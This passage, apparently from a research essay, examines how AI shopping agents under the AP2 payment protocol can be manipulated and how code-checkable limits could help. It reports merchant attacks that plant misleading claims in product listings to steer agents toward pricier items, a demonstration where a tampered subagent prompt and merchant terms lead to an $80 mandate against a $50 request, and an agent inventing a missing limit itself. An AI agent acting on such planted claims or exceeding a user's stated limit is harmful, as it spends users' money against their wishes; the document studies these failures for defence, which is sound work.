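AP2's signed shopping mandates have the same weakness. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early security test of the protocol, concluded that its signatures don't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) shows how a merchant can exploit this with an ordinary-looking factual claim in a product listing, such as that the cheaper of two products has been discontinued. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. The rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models and was 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.

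The resulting cart contains a real product at its displayed price, so the signatures are valid and the cart is internally consistent. Checks that Louck and colleagues built to compare a cart with the listing rejected none of 68 such carts. They also tested a rule that asks the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two matching products and the user hasn't set a budget. The rule flagged all 68 carts. When users legitimately wanted a more expensive product, it asked for confirmation on all 16 requests without a budget and none of the eight with one.

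A stated budget works like a predicate because code can test a purchase against it. AP2 has fields for such limits, but its sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty, so the software has no limits to check and finds no violations. Similarly, a manifest that is missing an item passes its checks because they cover only the items listed.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 threats to AP2. In one of its demonstrations, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A subagent is supposed to compare the proposed mandate with this request, but a change to its prompt has made it accept deviations that seem well explained. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation, and the orchestrator drafts a mandate with an $80 limit. The approval screen explains the difference as headroom for the checkout,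 no warning appears, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80.

If each limit in the mandate had a quotation beside it, code could reject a limit of $80 next to the words "no more than $50". Aviv and colleagues similarly recommend that the screen show the exact maximum and refuse any amount above the user's limit. They also list a case with no attacker, in which the agent fills in a missing limit itself instead of asking.

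### Requirements that code can't test

All the requirements in Chen and colleagues' study concern a few settings with whole-number values. Many real requests don't fit this form. For example, the manager might ask for a tactful note to the vendor whose invoice is in dispute, and no combination of "equals" and "at most" conditions can test whether the note is tactful.

Code may still be able to enforce a fairly large share of requirements. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that it can enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks, often with a check as simple as validating a tool's inputs. Those benchmarks have written policies, though, and a person's casual instructions may be harder to test.

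The remaining requirements have to be handled differently. *U-Define* (2026), a study of planning tools, proposes formal checks for rules that a plan must never break and a model's judgement for preferences. *TellOnce* (2026), which presents a system for learning lasting rules from users' corrections, divides rules into more categories. Code checks rules such as a word limit or a required field, and a model checks rules that need interpretation. If a rule is clear but no check for it proves reliable, the agent still sees it as guidance. If a rule's meaning remains ambiguous, the system doesn't use it.

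A manifest for the invoices could treat its items the same way. Code would test the count, the deadline and the approval condition, and a model would judge whether the note is tactful. The request for tact would have no predicate, but it would still reach the subagent as a signed quotation from the manager. Chen and colleagues didn't test manifests that contain only quotations, so it isn't clear how much protection quotations provide by themselves.
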